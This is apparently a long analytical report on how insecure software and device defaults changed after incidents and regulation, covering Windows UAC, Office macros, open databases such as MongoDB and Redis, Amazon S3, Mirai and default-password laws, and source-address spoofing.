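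From Windows 7 on, Microsoft let many Windows components get full rights without a prompt by default, while other companies' programs still triggered one. DeVaan defended this with a test on two groups of users. The chance of seeing more than two prompts in a session, the point at which people became irritated, was 1 in 6.7 with Vista's setting and 1 in 24 with the new one. The groups did not differ meaningfully in how often Microsoft's security software removed malware from their PCs.

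The malware result only weakly supports the new default. DeVaan gives no group sizes, and the test ran on an early build that hardly anyone was attacking, so it could not show what malware authors would do once hundreds of millions of PCs had the setting. Critics had already found that a program could turn UAC off without a prompt. DeVaan's post defended the design, but on 6 February 2009 eWeek reported that Microsoft had given in and would require a prompt for changes to UAC itself (Prince, 2009).

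Attackers learned to misuse the exempted components. *Windows Administrator Protection*, published in January 2026 by Google's security research team, Project Zero, cites a public collection of 81 techniques for getting past UAC and notes that malware regularly uses known ones. Microsoft has fixed some of them but had not committed to fixing them all, because UAC was not a security boundary. Project Zero's account suggests that the Windows 7 default was less secure than Vista's, since most routes past UAC on Vista at least showed a prompt. Russinovich had argued that it was no less secure, because malware could trick people into approving a prompt anyway. If users approve about nine in ten prompts, the protection lost was modest.

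### Administrator Protection

Microsoft's replacement for the split token is Administrator Protection, a Windows 11 feature. It gives full rights to a separate, hidden account that Windows creates, according to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*. When the user approves a task with a fingerprint, face or PIN, Windows makes a token for that account and destroys the token when the program ends. Because the hidden account has its own folder and settings, malware in the user's account can no longer plant an add-on for approved programs to load. Windows components are no longer exempt from prompts. Microsoft calls the feature a security boundary and has promised to fix reported ways around it.

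Before the release, Microsoft asked a Google Project Zero researcher to look for such ways. The researcher found nine, and Microsoft fixed them all. One had become practical only because of how the new feature created its tokens.

Old software has been the greater obstacle. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) gave developers guidance in May, and administrator protection appeared in an optional update that autumn. By 1 December Microsoft had disabled it because of a compatibility problem. It returned to test versions in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists it as off by default in the current release. Microsoft advises against using it on PCs that need certain tools for running virtual machines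 or Linux, and some installers fail because they can't reach files in the user's own account. One person in a discussion under Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* turned it off because it asked for approval to open Task Manager.

Nearly twenty years after Vista, the owner of a new home PC is still normally an administrator with a split token. This default is far better than XP's, but only people who look for the stronger design get it.

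Microsoft has moved faster with drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware and that run in its core. It has stopped trusting an old category of signed drivers by default, apart from a list of exceptions. Each PC checks its own drivers for at least 100 hours and three restarts before Windows begins to block any. In October 2026 Microsoft also began turning on memory integrity, which protects that core from tampering, on PCs already in use. Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* says that Windows checks whether a PC is ready and leaves the setting alone if someone has explicitly turned it off. Checking each machine first removes much of the risk that makes a platform's owner hesitate to change a default.

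### Macros in Office files

Microsoft took the same approach with Office in 2022. Companies use macros, which are small programs inside documents, to automate spreadsheets. For years, criminals emailed fake invoices with macros that installed malware. Before running these macros, Office showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button, and the criminals included text in the document urging the reader to click it.

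In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio would block macros in files from the internet. Office already kept macros off by default, but a user could enable them by clicking a button. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive through a browser or email program. When Office finds macros in a labelled file, it now shows a red bar without that button. To run the macros, a user has to close the document and remove the label in the file's properties, or an administrator has to mark the source as trusted.

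A company that alone controls a platform can reverse a safe default as quickly as it can introduce one. Microsoft withdrew the change in early July after complaints from customers whose everyday spreadsheets had stopped working. It gave so little notice that some administrators learned of the withdrawal only when the red bar disappeared. Security researchers protested, and Microsoft resumed the change before the end of the month, with clearer instructions.

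The email security company Proofpoint found that the number of attackers' campaigns using macros in attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most customers didn't have the new default yet when the count ended, and the figure also includes an older kind of Excel macro that Microsoft had disabled separately in January. Much of the fall probably came from criminals who read the announcement and changed their methods early.

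Proofpoint found that campaigns using container files (such as disk images and ZIP archives) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same months. Disk images were useful because the downloaded image carried the Mark of the Web but the files inside it did not. Microsoft fixed this in November 2022. Criminals then tried OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, where they could hide a script behind a picture of a button. Proofpoint counted six such campaigns in December and more than 50 in January 2023. That spring, Microsoft began blocking dangerous file types inside OneNote too.

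## Databases without passwords: mass attacks and a new default

MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch, three databases that spread among web developers in the early 2010s, shipped for years with settings that let anyone who could connect read, change or delete the data. In January 2017 criminals erased tens of thousands of these databases within a few weeks. Microsoft can change a setting on PCs that people already own, but the developers of these databases could change only the next version, which many users got through packages or images made by others. MongoDB's developers finished changing their default in December 2017. Elasticsearch's developers did not require a password until 2022.

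### Binding and authentication

A database server provides data to programs that connect to it, and two separate settings control who can get that data. Network binding sets which of the machine's addresses the server accepts connections on. If it is set to the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it is set to 0.0.0.0, which stands for every address the machine has, anyone whose traffic reaches the machine can connect too. Authentication sets whether a connected program must prove its identity, usually with a password.

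| | No password | Password required |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback binding | Any program on the machine has full access | Programs on the machine need the password |
| All addresses | Anyone who can reach the machine has full access | Strangers can connect but need the password |

If a database accepts connections on all addresses without a password, and its server is connected directly to the internet, anyone can get the data unless a firewall blocks the traffic. Restricting the addresses or requiring a password prevents this. Loopback binding, which allows connections only from the same machine, works for a developer who runs everything on one laptop, but not for a company whose website and database run on different machines. A password works for both, though somebody has to set it up in every program that uses the database.

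### Why they shipped open

In 2015 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, described a security model in which letting untrusted programs connect was "totally insecure" and owners had to protect the database themselves. He believed nearly all users ran Redis inside a protected network, and that extra security would have made the software more complex to benefit a tiny minority. Fiebig and Feldmann, in *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores*, accept that this was a fair trade-off for the original setting, an isolated network segment behind a company's web servers.

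Then developers started renting servers in the cloud. A rented machine often has its own public internet address and no company firewall in front of it, so a database that was safe on the office network is open to anyone on the internet. *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a 2015 post by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found that the vast majority of open MongoDB servers ran on cloud providers such as DigitalOcean and Amazon.

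Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) points out that open settings also made a new database easy to try. But trials turn into real systems. *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021), from Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, describes a team that skips security because it has only sample data on a local network. When the project succeeds, the team puts it into production, and nobody goes back to add a password. Older databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL had fairly secure defaults, according to Shodan, so a database could be popular without open defaults.

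### Incident pressure

Incident pressure is the push to change a default after visible, repeated losses that people can trace to one setting. If the losses are invisible, nobody who could act knows about them. People can dismiss a single loss as bad luck. And if they can't trace the losses to a setting, they may demand better security without agreeing on what the vendor should change, as partly happened with the Windows worms.

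For years, open databases caused repeated, traceable harm that their owners mostly didn't notice, because a thief who copies a database leaves it working. In early 2015 three students found 39,890 open MongoDB databases, according to Saarland University's *Cybersecurity students from Saarbrücken discover security gaps in 39,890 online databases* (2015). One, apparently a phone company's, held the addresses and phone numbers of about eight million French customers. The exposure put those customers at risk but caused no outage for the company to investigate. By contrast, a criminal who deletes the data and demands money harms the owner directly.

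### Five years of warnings about MongoDB

In February 2012 the user Roman Shtylman reported that MongoDB's default installation didn't restrict connections to the local machine. Another user, Jonas H, asked for this restriction, called loopback binding, in *mongod should not bind to 0.0.0.0 by default*, to protect "stupid people (like me)". MongoDB's developers took a little over two years to act on Shtylman's report. From version 2.6.0, the packages that most Linux users installed came with loopback binding, according to Ottenheimer's *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* and an earlier post for the company. But the developers still maintained the older 2.4 series, and Shodan found that a 2.4 release from April 2015 accepted connections on all addresses.

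Shodan counted nearly 30,000 open servers in July 2015, holding 595 terabytes of data. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported at least 35,000 that December. Some people had already started vandalizing them. According to the security company Duo, a scan found hundreds of servers with a database whose name was a message to the owner that the data was gone because there was no password.

The ransom attacks began in December 2016. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, first reported them on 27 December, according to eWeek's *Ransomware Attacks Impact More than 10,000 MongoDB Databases* (2017). SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) gives the count of hijacked databases as 200 at first, 2,000 by 3 January, 10,500 by 6 January and 27,000 by 9 January. A day later, KrebsOnSecurity (2017) put the total at at least 29,000, with over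 52,000 MongoDB servers open to anyone.

The attackers searched Shodan for open servers, connected without a password, listed the databases, deleted them and left a note asking for bitcoin. Some may have copied the data first. Several groups competed, and each replaced the last one's note with its own, so a victim often couldn't tell who had the data, if anyone did. Hardly any of those who paid got their data back. *Hands Off my Database* (2019), a study of ransom attacks on databases, traced 160 payments to the attackers' known addresses, totalling 26.35 bitcoin. That is about one payment for every 180 databases erased, though attackers may have had other addresses that nobody recorded.

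By the end of January, Rapid7's scan found about 56,000 MongoDB servers and 18,000 Elasticsearch servers on the internet, and attackers had compromised half of the former and 58% of the latter. A researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity concluded that most victims hadn't noticed, because so many wiped servers were still online.

MongoDB's developers then made the server program accept connections only from its own machine by default, a setting that had previously come from the installation packages. Their ticket SERVER-28229, *Bind to localhost by default* (2017), records the change in a development release that May. Anyone who starts the server without choosing an address also gets a warning that explains why other machines can't connect. The change reached ordinary users with version 3.6 in December.

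The attacks probably prompted the change, although the ticket doesn't mention them. Users had asked for the change since 2012, and the developers made it within months of the January wave. ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017) reports that three attackers hit 26,000 servers within days in September 2017, but those attacks did not prompt the change because the new default was already written and awaiting release.

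### Why safe packages did not prevent the attacks

When the attacks came, MongoDB's main Linux packages had been safe by default for more than two years. Press coverage tended to blame either the default or the users, and each explanation was right for some of the servers. KrebsOnSecurity wrote that a default installation let anyone in, while The Next Web's *MongoDB "ransomware" exists because people are bad at security* (2017) blamed users in its headline.

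Many of the open servers ran old versions. Shodan's December 2015 post lists the five most common versions among them. Three belonged to the 2.4 series, which predates the change, and accounted for 7,038 servers. Their owners had installed an open database and left it alone. A new default protects new copies, but the old ones stay exposed until someone replaces or repairs them.

The other two versions belonged to the 3.0 series and accounted for 4,266 servers, all installed or upgraded after the packages became safe. Some owners had presumably opened the network themselves. Shodan suggested that others had upgraded but kept their old configuration file, which still allowed connections from anywhere. Others had probably downloaded MongoDB as a plain archive, which lacked the configuration file that set loopback binding in the packages. Without that file, the server program still accepted connections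 on every address. Version 3.6 fixed this for the archive, but not for servers whose old configuration file contained the open setting.

Container images keep producing new open databases because the people who build them usually change MongoDB's setting from loopback binding to accepting connections on all addresses. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, searched Docker Hub, a public library of images, and found 763 that start MongoDB this way without a password. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. Other people copy the setting into their own projects, so a setting written for one developer's test can end up in a company's live system.

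An image like this is harmless until its user "publishes" the port, which makes Docker, the program that runs the container, forward outside traffic to it. Many setup instructions include that step. Docker warns that publishing a port is "insecure by default" because it opens the port to the outside world as well as to the host. The database can stay open even with the host's firewall on. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, shows that traffic to a published port bypasses the usual firewall rule to refuse all incoming connections.

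### Redis, Elasticsearch and Amazon S3

In late 2015 antirez, the creator of Redis, grew tired of minor security reports and published a much worse attack on it. Anyone who could reach an open Redis server could change where it saved its data. An attacker could store a login key in the database, have Redis save it in the folder where the machine kept its list of accepted keys, and then log in to the machine. antirez worked out the attack in about five minutes, and criminals used it almost at once.

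Fiebig and Feldmann were counting exposed servers daily at the time, so their data provide the best measurement of how owners respond to incidents. The number of open Redis servers grew by about 62 a day until early November. Once news of the attack spread, it fell by more than two thirds in about a month. In January 2016 it began to rise again, by about 109 a day. Open servers running memcached, a similar program that the attack didn't affect, increased by about 170 a day over the whole period. The Redis attack therefore very likely caused the fall, although some servers may have disappeared because attackers had wrecked them. Fiebig and Feldmann conclude that administrators stayed alert for roughly a month.

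For the next version, 3.2, antirez built "protected mode". He didn't trust plain loopback binding, because people who found that they couldn't connect would delete the line and end up fully exposed. Protected mode works as follows:

1. The server accepts connections on every address.
2. If the owner has set neither a password nor a specific address, it checks where each connection comes from.
3. Programs on the same machine can use the database normally.
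4. All others get an error message that explains the danger and lists the ways to allow access, including setting a password.

The message reaches people when they want to change the setting. In 2018 antirez reported that most of the newer servers he could find on Shodan refused connections from strangers, but a great many Redis 4.0 servers were still open. Some makers of virtual machine images had removed protected mode because it annoyed people, without their users knowing. He concluded that a safe default that is trivial to disable reduces incidents somewhat but doesn't make them rare.

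The official Redis container image also turns protected mode off so that other containers can connect, according to a copy of its instructions at CNCFStack. Docker (2022) reported more than a billion downloads of the image by August 2022. That count includes automatic and repeated downloads, so the number of servers is far smaller, but many users only ever get the image's default.

Elasticsearch took longer to require a password by default. Since version 2.0 in 2015, it had accepted connections only from the same machine unless users changed the setting, but anyone who opened it to the network still had a database without a password. The necessary security features weren't all free until version 7.1, and users had to turn them on until version 8.0, in February 2022. New installations now generate their own password and encryption keys when they first start. Elastic chose unique passwords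 because a default password shared across installations gives a false sense of security. Systems upgraded from an earlier version keep their old settings, which avoids breaking them but leaves any without a password unprotected.

S3, the storage service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a different case because its storage areas, called buckets, have always been private by default (AWS, 2022). Data leaked when customers opened a bucket, often by granting wider access than they realized. In 2018, after a series of such leaks, AWS added Block Public Access, which keeps a bucket private even if another setting would make it public. It was on by default only for buckets that customers created through the website. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that it would be on by default for all new buckets, including those created by programs, from April 2023. The rollout took about three weeks,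 since AWS runs every copy of S3 itself. The change did not affect existing buckets, presumably because some hold public websites.

| Product | Early warning | Trigger | Safer default | Lag from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, main packages | February 2012 | User's report | 2014 | Just over 2 years |
| MongoDB, all distributions | February 2012 | Ransom wave, January 2017 | December 2017 | Nearly 6 years |
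| Redis | Early 2015 | Published attack, late 2015 | 2016 | Over a year |
| Elasticsearch, passwords | August 2015 | Ransom wave, January 2017, and unsecured trials | February 2022 | 6½ years |
| Amazon S3, all new buckets | 2017 | Leaks from opened buckets | April 2023 | About 6 years |

Elasticsearch lost a larger share of its exposed servers than MongoDB in January 2017 but changed its default four years after MongoDB did, so the attacks alone don't explain the order. The safe setting was probably harder for Elastic to adopt. MongoDB's developers had to change one address, while Elastic's had to give away features the company had sold and then automate the passwords and encryption keys.

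### Who is responsible once the network is open

MongoDB's chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, told The Next Web that if users turn on networking without authentication, "we can't help you at that point" (*MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default*, 2017). He said users had to do this consciously, and he hoped they would think about it.

This position is reasonable about the binding, which the user did change, but weaker about the password. Someone whose website runs on another machine has to open the database to the network, but they mean to allow connections only from that machine. The missing password is still MongoDB's default, and they may never have thought about it. The server could have refused outside connections until the owner set a password or explicitly declined one, much as Redis already did.

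van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *All your (data)base are belong to us*, divide the responsibility in a similar way. They studied 60,427 Elasticsearch, MySQL and MariaDB servers that attackers had wiped between 2021 and 2024. Users who deliberately remove a password need education, they argue, but improving the default installation is the publisher's job.

Their comparison of products supports their conclusion. About two thirds of the wiped servers ran Elasticsearch, although the internet had roughly a hundred times as many MySQL servers as Elasticsearch servers. The wiped servers were counted over three years and all servers in a single month, so the figures don't give an infection rate, but this difference is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Of the wiped Elasticsearch servers, 89% ran a version older than 8.0.

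The other 11% had the safe default, so their owners had probably weakened it. Van Liebergen and colleagues also blame users for most MySQL cases, because 98% of those servers had a version that includes a script for securing the installation. That argument is less convincing, because the script runs only if the user starts it, and a person who never ran it kept the installer's settings.

They also estimate that only 7.6% of Elasticsearch servers had moved to version 8 after two and a half years. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate comes from about 1,000 servers whose version was visible without a password, and servers that require one normally don't reveal their version. If the estimate were accurate, version 8 servers, which had 11% of the infections, would have been wiped disproportionately often. More likely, both percentages mainly describe servers that someone had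 left open.

### How many are still open

*NoSQL Breakdown*, a 2020 study, scanned 67.7 million addresses at cloud providers and found 12,276 databases that were open or otherwise badly configured. Strangers could have altered the content of 742 websites through some of these databases.

More recent counts differ sharply between products. For MongoDB, Morag's January 2026 search on Shodan found more than 200,000 servers, of which about 3,100 were fully open. Shodan had found 35,000 open ones in December 2015, so the number fell by about 90%. The two counts may define "open" differently, and part of the fall must come from owners who retired old servers or moved to MongoDB's hosted service, which is secure by default. Still, a drop this large is consistent with the new default taking effect slowly, as new copies replaced old ones.

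The number of Redis servers found without a password, by contrast, rose. A scan in August 2015 found 35,330, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). In October 2025, *RediShell*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reported about 60,000 among the 330,000 Redis servers on the internet. Wiz also found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from a container image. Those images can't fully explain the difference from MongoDB, whose official image also runs without a password unless the user supplies one. Redis use may have grown more, and the two scans used different methods.

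Van Liebergen and colleagues put test database servers online with an empty password, and the servers survived for 14 hours on average. The attackers copied at most the first ten rows of each table before deleting everything, so they could not return the rest to a victim who paid. Of the 3,100 open MongoDB servers in Morag's data, 1,416 already contained a ransom note, and more than 98% of the notes listed the same bitcoin address for payment.

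## Default passwords on connected devices: banned by law

For years, makers of cameras, video recorders and home routers shipped every unit of a model with the same password. In 2016, malware called Mirai used those passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. Unlike the owner of a wiped database, who lost data and so had a reason to add a password, the owner of a hijacked camera usually lost nothing, because the camera kept working while criminals used it to attack somebody else. California and the United Kingdom then passed laws restricting the passwords such products may have. California's law took effect in 2020 and the United Kingdom's in 2024.

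### Why every unit had the same password

A manufacturer normally copies one software image onto every unit of a model. If the image contains the password, the manufacturer can print it in the manual and support staff can read it out to any caller. Giving each unit its own password adds work on the production line, because the factory has to generate the password, store it in that unit and attach a matching label. If the buyer loses the label, support staff may be unable to help.

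The company that sells a device may not have chosen its default password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) traces six of the passwords Mirai tried to cameras labelled HiSilicon, after a company whose chips go into cameras sold under many brands. Those passwords probably came with the supplier's software, much as open settings came with the container images of databases.

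Owners had little chance of noticing an infection. Most hijacked devices searched for other devices to infect at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second, far too little to slow a home connection. Attacks used more bandwidth, but many lasted only seconds or minutes. The harm also crossed borders, with 41.5% of the infected devices in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam and half of the targets in the United States. As in the invented camera example at the start, most of the damage fell on people other than the owners.

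### How Mirai spread

Mirai built a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that follow one controller's orders. Each infected device helped to find the next one:

1. It contacted internet addresses at random, looking for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine and typing commands.
2. When a machine answered, it tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62 pairs of usernames and passwords.
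3. If one worked, it sent the machine's address and login to a server run by the attackers.
4. A separate program logged in, worked out what kind of device it was and installed the malware.
5. The malware shut down rival malware and the services it could have used to get in, then began its own search while waiting for orders.

Such a short list worked because so many devices shared each password. Suppose a camera accepts one of the 62 pairs, and each attack tries ten different pairs from the list at random. One attack succeeds about 16% of the time, and at least one of four attacks succeeds slightly more than half the time. If each camera instead had its own random password of eight lowercase letters and digits, an attacker would face 2.8 trillion possibilities, and learning one camera's password would not help with the next.

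Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices in 20 hours. On 21 September it hit the news site KrebsOnSecurity with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, the largest attack the site had recorded. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that translates website names into addresses, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation, and that the other sites were disrupted only because they also used Dyn.

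The researchers measured the botnet with a network telescope, which records all traffic sent to a large block of addresses, in this case 4.7 million. They could identify Mirai's probes because each contained the address it was sent to in a field where other software puts a random number. Chance alone would have produced about 86 such packets in seven months, but the telescope recorded 116.2 billion. These came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of devices, because internet providers keep reassigning addresses. The researchers therefore counted the devices that were searching at the start of each hour.

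By that count, the botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016 and peaked at 600,000 in late November. The peak came just after new versions of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers, so the earlier figure is the better estimate of how many devices the attackers took over through factory passwords alone.

### Regulation of a default

Regulating a default means setting a legal rule for the settings a product must have when it is sold, and enforcing that rule against the seller. An authority checks whether products on sale meet the rule.

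A legal ban suits a case like Mirai because it doesn't depend on the buyer or the maker caring about the harm. It also protects careful makers from being undercut by rivals that don't pay for unique password labels, which add a cost without a benefit shoppers can see. A rule puts the same cost on everyone. The US Federal Trade Commission had already brought cases against some device makers over poor security, but each case dealt with one company after its products were on sale.

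Britain tried a voluntary approach first. In 2018 the government published a Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security (IoT, the "internet of things", means connected devices). The first of its 13 guidelines was not to use default passwords. In June 2020 the European standards body ETSI published similar guidance as a formal standard, EN 303 645. Manufacturers could ignore both. In *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a survey of manufacturers from before the British ban, 17 of 33 said that all their products met the password rule. Companies that answer a government survey about security are probably more careful than most, so the share across the market was likely lower. The industry representatives in the survey strongly agreed that basic requirements were needed, which makes sense if careful companies were tired of competing with less careful ones.

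### What the rules require

| | California, SB-327 | UK Act and regulations | ETSI EN 303 645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force since 2020 | Law, in force since April 2024 | Voluntary standard, 2020 |
| Password rule | Unique to each device, or the user must create a new login before first use | Unique per product, or defined by the user | Unique per device, or defined by the user |
| Predictable unique passwords | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Makers must reduce the risk of automated guessing |
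| Products | Anything that can connect to the internet and has an IP or Bluetooth address | Consumer products, with exceptions such as laptops | Consumer devices |
| Maximum penalty | None stated | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | None |

California's law is the least direct of the three. As given in LegiScan's *CA SB327*, it mainly requires a device to have a "reasonable security feature or features" that suit its function and the information it handles. Under Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), a device that people can log in to from outside the local network counts as having a reasonable feature if its preprogrammed password is "unique to each device manufactured" or if the user has to create a new login before first getting access.

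So SB-327 doesn't strictly ban shared passwords. It gives makers one way to comply, and a maker that used a shared password could still argue that something else made the device reasonably secure, though that would be hard to win after Mirai. Lawyers also weren't sure that a good password is enough. ZwillGen's *California on the Verge of Passing Nation's First Internet of Things Law* says it "arguably" is, but the password clause is itself subject to the general duty. Buyers can't sue under the law, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*, so enforcement is left to the state's lawyers.

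The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 2022 left the details to a set of regulations, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023). Under these regulations, passwords must be "unique per product" or "defined by the user of the product". A unique password must not be based on a counter, as "password1" and "password2" are, or on public information. It also must not be based on a serial number, unless the maker scrambles the number with a method that meets good industry practice.

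The UK rule does not apply while a product is in its factory state. A camera can still arrive with the password "admin" if that password only lets the buyer start the setup and choose a new one. *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation*, a commentary on the draft, calls this practical but not ideal. The exception makes sense for a device that does nothing until someone sets it up. But if a camera goes online and accepts logins from strangers before setup, the exception allows the same weakness that Mirai exploited.

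ETSI's wording is deliberately almost the same as the UK's. A maker that meets the standard's password provisions counts as meeting the UK rule, and so does one whose product holds a current security label from Singapore or Japan. This lets a company design one product for several markets. The UK exempts desktop and laptop computers. Feedback to the government in 2021 suggested that their supply chains needed more thought, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*.

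The UK rules also regulate passwords but not network exposure, the other setting that mattered for databases. Mirai could infect a device only if it could guess the password and the device accepted Telnet connections from anywhere on the internet. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended closing such services by default and limiting remote access to the local network or to specific providers. ETSI's standard has a separate provision on disabling unused interfaces, but the UK did not make it compulsory.

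### A rule that an inspector can check

An inspector can test for a shared password by buying two cameras of the same model and comparing their passwords. If the passwords match and neither camera makes the buyer replace it, the model fails. The maker can do little to dispute the result, and it can run the same test before shipping.

"Reasonable security" has no such test. Somebody has to decide what suits a particular device and the data it collects, and the maker's expert may disagree with the state's. Keller and Heckman's *California Enacts First IoT Cybersecurity Law* describes this flexibility as an advantage because it avoids "one-size-fits-all" criteria that could hold back new designs. That is a fair point about security as a whole, since a fixed rule about passwords doesn't address weaknesses in a phone app or the maker's servers. But only the fixed rule gives a small company a clear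 answer about whether it may ship a camera.

Even the UK rule requires some judgment to apply. Its last condition forbids unique passwords that are "otherwise guessable" by the standards of a skilled cryptographer. A tester can find a shared password by comparing two cameras, but may need to check dozens of cameras, or look at how the factory generates passwords, to find a pattern.

### Enforcement and evidence of effect

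The UK law applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces it. In the law's first year, OPSS (2025) assessed 82 products, including connected home devices and products for children, and found that 75% of those the law covered failed to comply in some way.

That figure combines three requirements that OPSS checked: the password rule, a published contact for reporting security problems, and a published period for updates. It therefore doesn't show how many products broke the password rule. A camera that meets that rule still fails if its maker's website doesn't give the update period. The products also weren't a random sample of the market. High failure rates are common in checks like these, even under older laws. In the same year, OPSS tested 128 children's costumes from online marketplaces, and over 80% broke toy safety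 rules that dated from 2011.

In its second year, OPSS completed more than 100 product assessments but did not report a compliance rate. It described the work as support for businesses and "building evidence for future enforcement".

Penalties seem to have played little part so far. Herrington Carmichael's *The UK has introduced new safety rules for connected products* gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of revenue, but none of the three OPSS lists of formal actions checked here includes an action under the connected-products law. The list for the law's first months includes life jackets, batteries and furniture made from suspect timber, and those for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 are mostly about glass, plywood and toys. OPSS did notify businesses whose products failed, and some makers may have fixed their products after a letter or before the law took effect.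 Still, the 75% figure makes it hard to believe that widespread compliance explains the lack of cases.

Most surveys of the market don't measure whether devices still ship with shared default passwords. IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026) tracks whether makers give researchers a way to report flaws, which is a different requirement of the same law. Most people in the British router survey still had the factory login, but this doesn't show that other routers had the same one, and a random password unique to each router would be safe to keep.

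The ban's effect is unknown because neither OPSS's figures nor these surveys show how many devices on sale, or in people's homes, still accept a shared password. An internet-wide count is difficult because a researcher would have to try logging in to strangers' devices, which is a crime in many countries. It would be easier to buy two units each of a hundred popular cameras and routers, compare the passwords, and do the same a few years later. OPSS already buys products for testing and could publish its results for passwords separately. The government also has to publish a review of the regulations by April 2029.

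### Old devices and cheap imports

A ban on selling devices with default passwords does not protect devices already in use. Australia has a similar ban, which exempts everything made before 4 March 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices*. Restarting an infected device removed Mirai but left the factory password in place, so the device could soon be infected again. In a later test, the SANS Internet Storm Center put a video recorder online with its factory password, and 1,254 different addresses used that password to log in in less than 46 hours.

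Internet providers can do more about old devices than a sales rule can. Between September 2016 and February 2017, years before any ban took effect, infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network and by at least 80% on two others. These three networks accounted for about 30% of the total decline. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the operators took action, which is likely, since so many customers of one company probably wouldn't have fixed their cameras at the same time.

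Imports are harder to dismiss as someone else's responsibility. OPSS can send a notice to a shop in Manchester, but an unknown overseas seller may ignore one. Commsrisk reported good news about the best-known makers from the Foundation's survey but warned buyers to be wary on Amazon. OPSS can still reach such sellers through the marketplace. In April 2024 it served a dozen recall notices on online sellers based in China for life jackets and similar products, and Amazon, AliExpress and eBay removed the listings. It could do the same with cameras, but it would have to find each one first, and a seller can list the same camera again under another name.

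The bans also cover only devices sold where they apply, while attacks can come from devices anywhere. Neither the UK nor the United States was among the ten countries with the most Mirai infections. If manufacturers sell safe cameras in Britain but keep the old software on those sold elsewhere, British websites will face almost the same attacks as before. However, maintaining two versions of a product costs money, so a rule in a few rich markets may change what a factory makes for everyone. That is plausible for big brands that sell worldwide, but less so for a factory that sells mainly where no rule applies.

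### Predictable passwords and software flaws

A maker could meet California's wording with passwords that are unique but easy to work out. A router's password might be the last eight characters of an identifier that it broadcasts. The UK rule forbids deriving passwords this way unless the maker uses encryption or a keyed hash, which mixes the identifier with a secret key so that nobody can compute the password without the key. This works only while the key stays secret. If the maker stores the same key in every router, an attacker who takes one apart can compute the passwords of all the others. Random passwords avoid the problem, but the factory then has to match each one to the right label.

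The objection that attackers will use software flaws instead is partly right. Mirai's operators started doing so within four months, before any law banned default passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues called random passwords a first step and expected later attacks to target software flaws.

Still, removing shared passwords makes an attacker's work harder. Anyone can copy a list of 62 logins, and it keeps working for as long as the devices stay in use. A security flaw takes more skill to find, and the maker can fix it if it still supplies updates. Deutsche Telekom updated its routers soon after the November attack, and the botnet shrank again. The UK regulations require makers to publish how long they will supply updates but set no minimum, so a company can sell a camera in Britain with one month of updates if it publishes the date. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does set a minimum.

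## Permissive defaults that survived, and what the comparison shows

Open relays, Windows administrator accounts, databases without passwords and shared factory passwords are all permissive defaults that somebody eventually changed, at least in part. Choosing cases by their outcome causes selection bias, so these four can help explain how permissive defaults end but cannot show that they usually do.

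A partial remedy is to compare them with defaults that lasted despite similar warnings. Many networks still let their customers forge the source of their traffic. Most desktop programs can still read all of their user's files. For sixteen years npm, the main tool for installing JavaScript code, ran commands written by strangers during installation. Its owner changed that default in July 2026, so anyone making this comparison a month earlier would have counted it among the defaults that lasted.

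### Forged source addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address and a destination address. The sending computer fills in both, and routers need only the destination to deliver the packet, so a computer can give somebody else's address as the source. Attackers use this to hide, and also to send many servers small requests that give a victim's address as the source, so that the servers send much larger answers to the victim. In 2018 one such attack hit GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with 1.35 terabits of traffic per second.

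The customer's own internet provider can stop this by following the rule in *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000), which network engineers call BCP 38. If a customer has the 256 addresses that begin with 204.69.207, the provider's router forwards the customer's packets only if their source address is in that range. The customer can still forge a neighbor's address, but the victim can tell which network the attack came from. Filtering interfered with a few services, such as an early scheme that let mobile devices keep their home address, but engineers had already designed a way around that problem.

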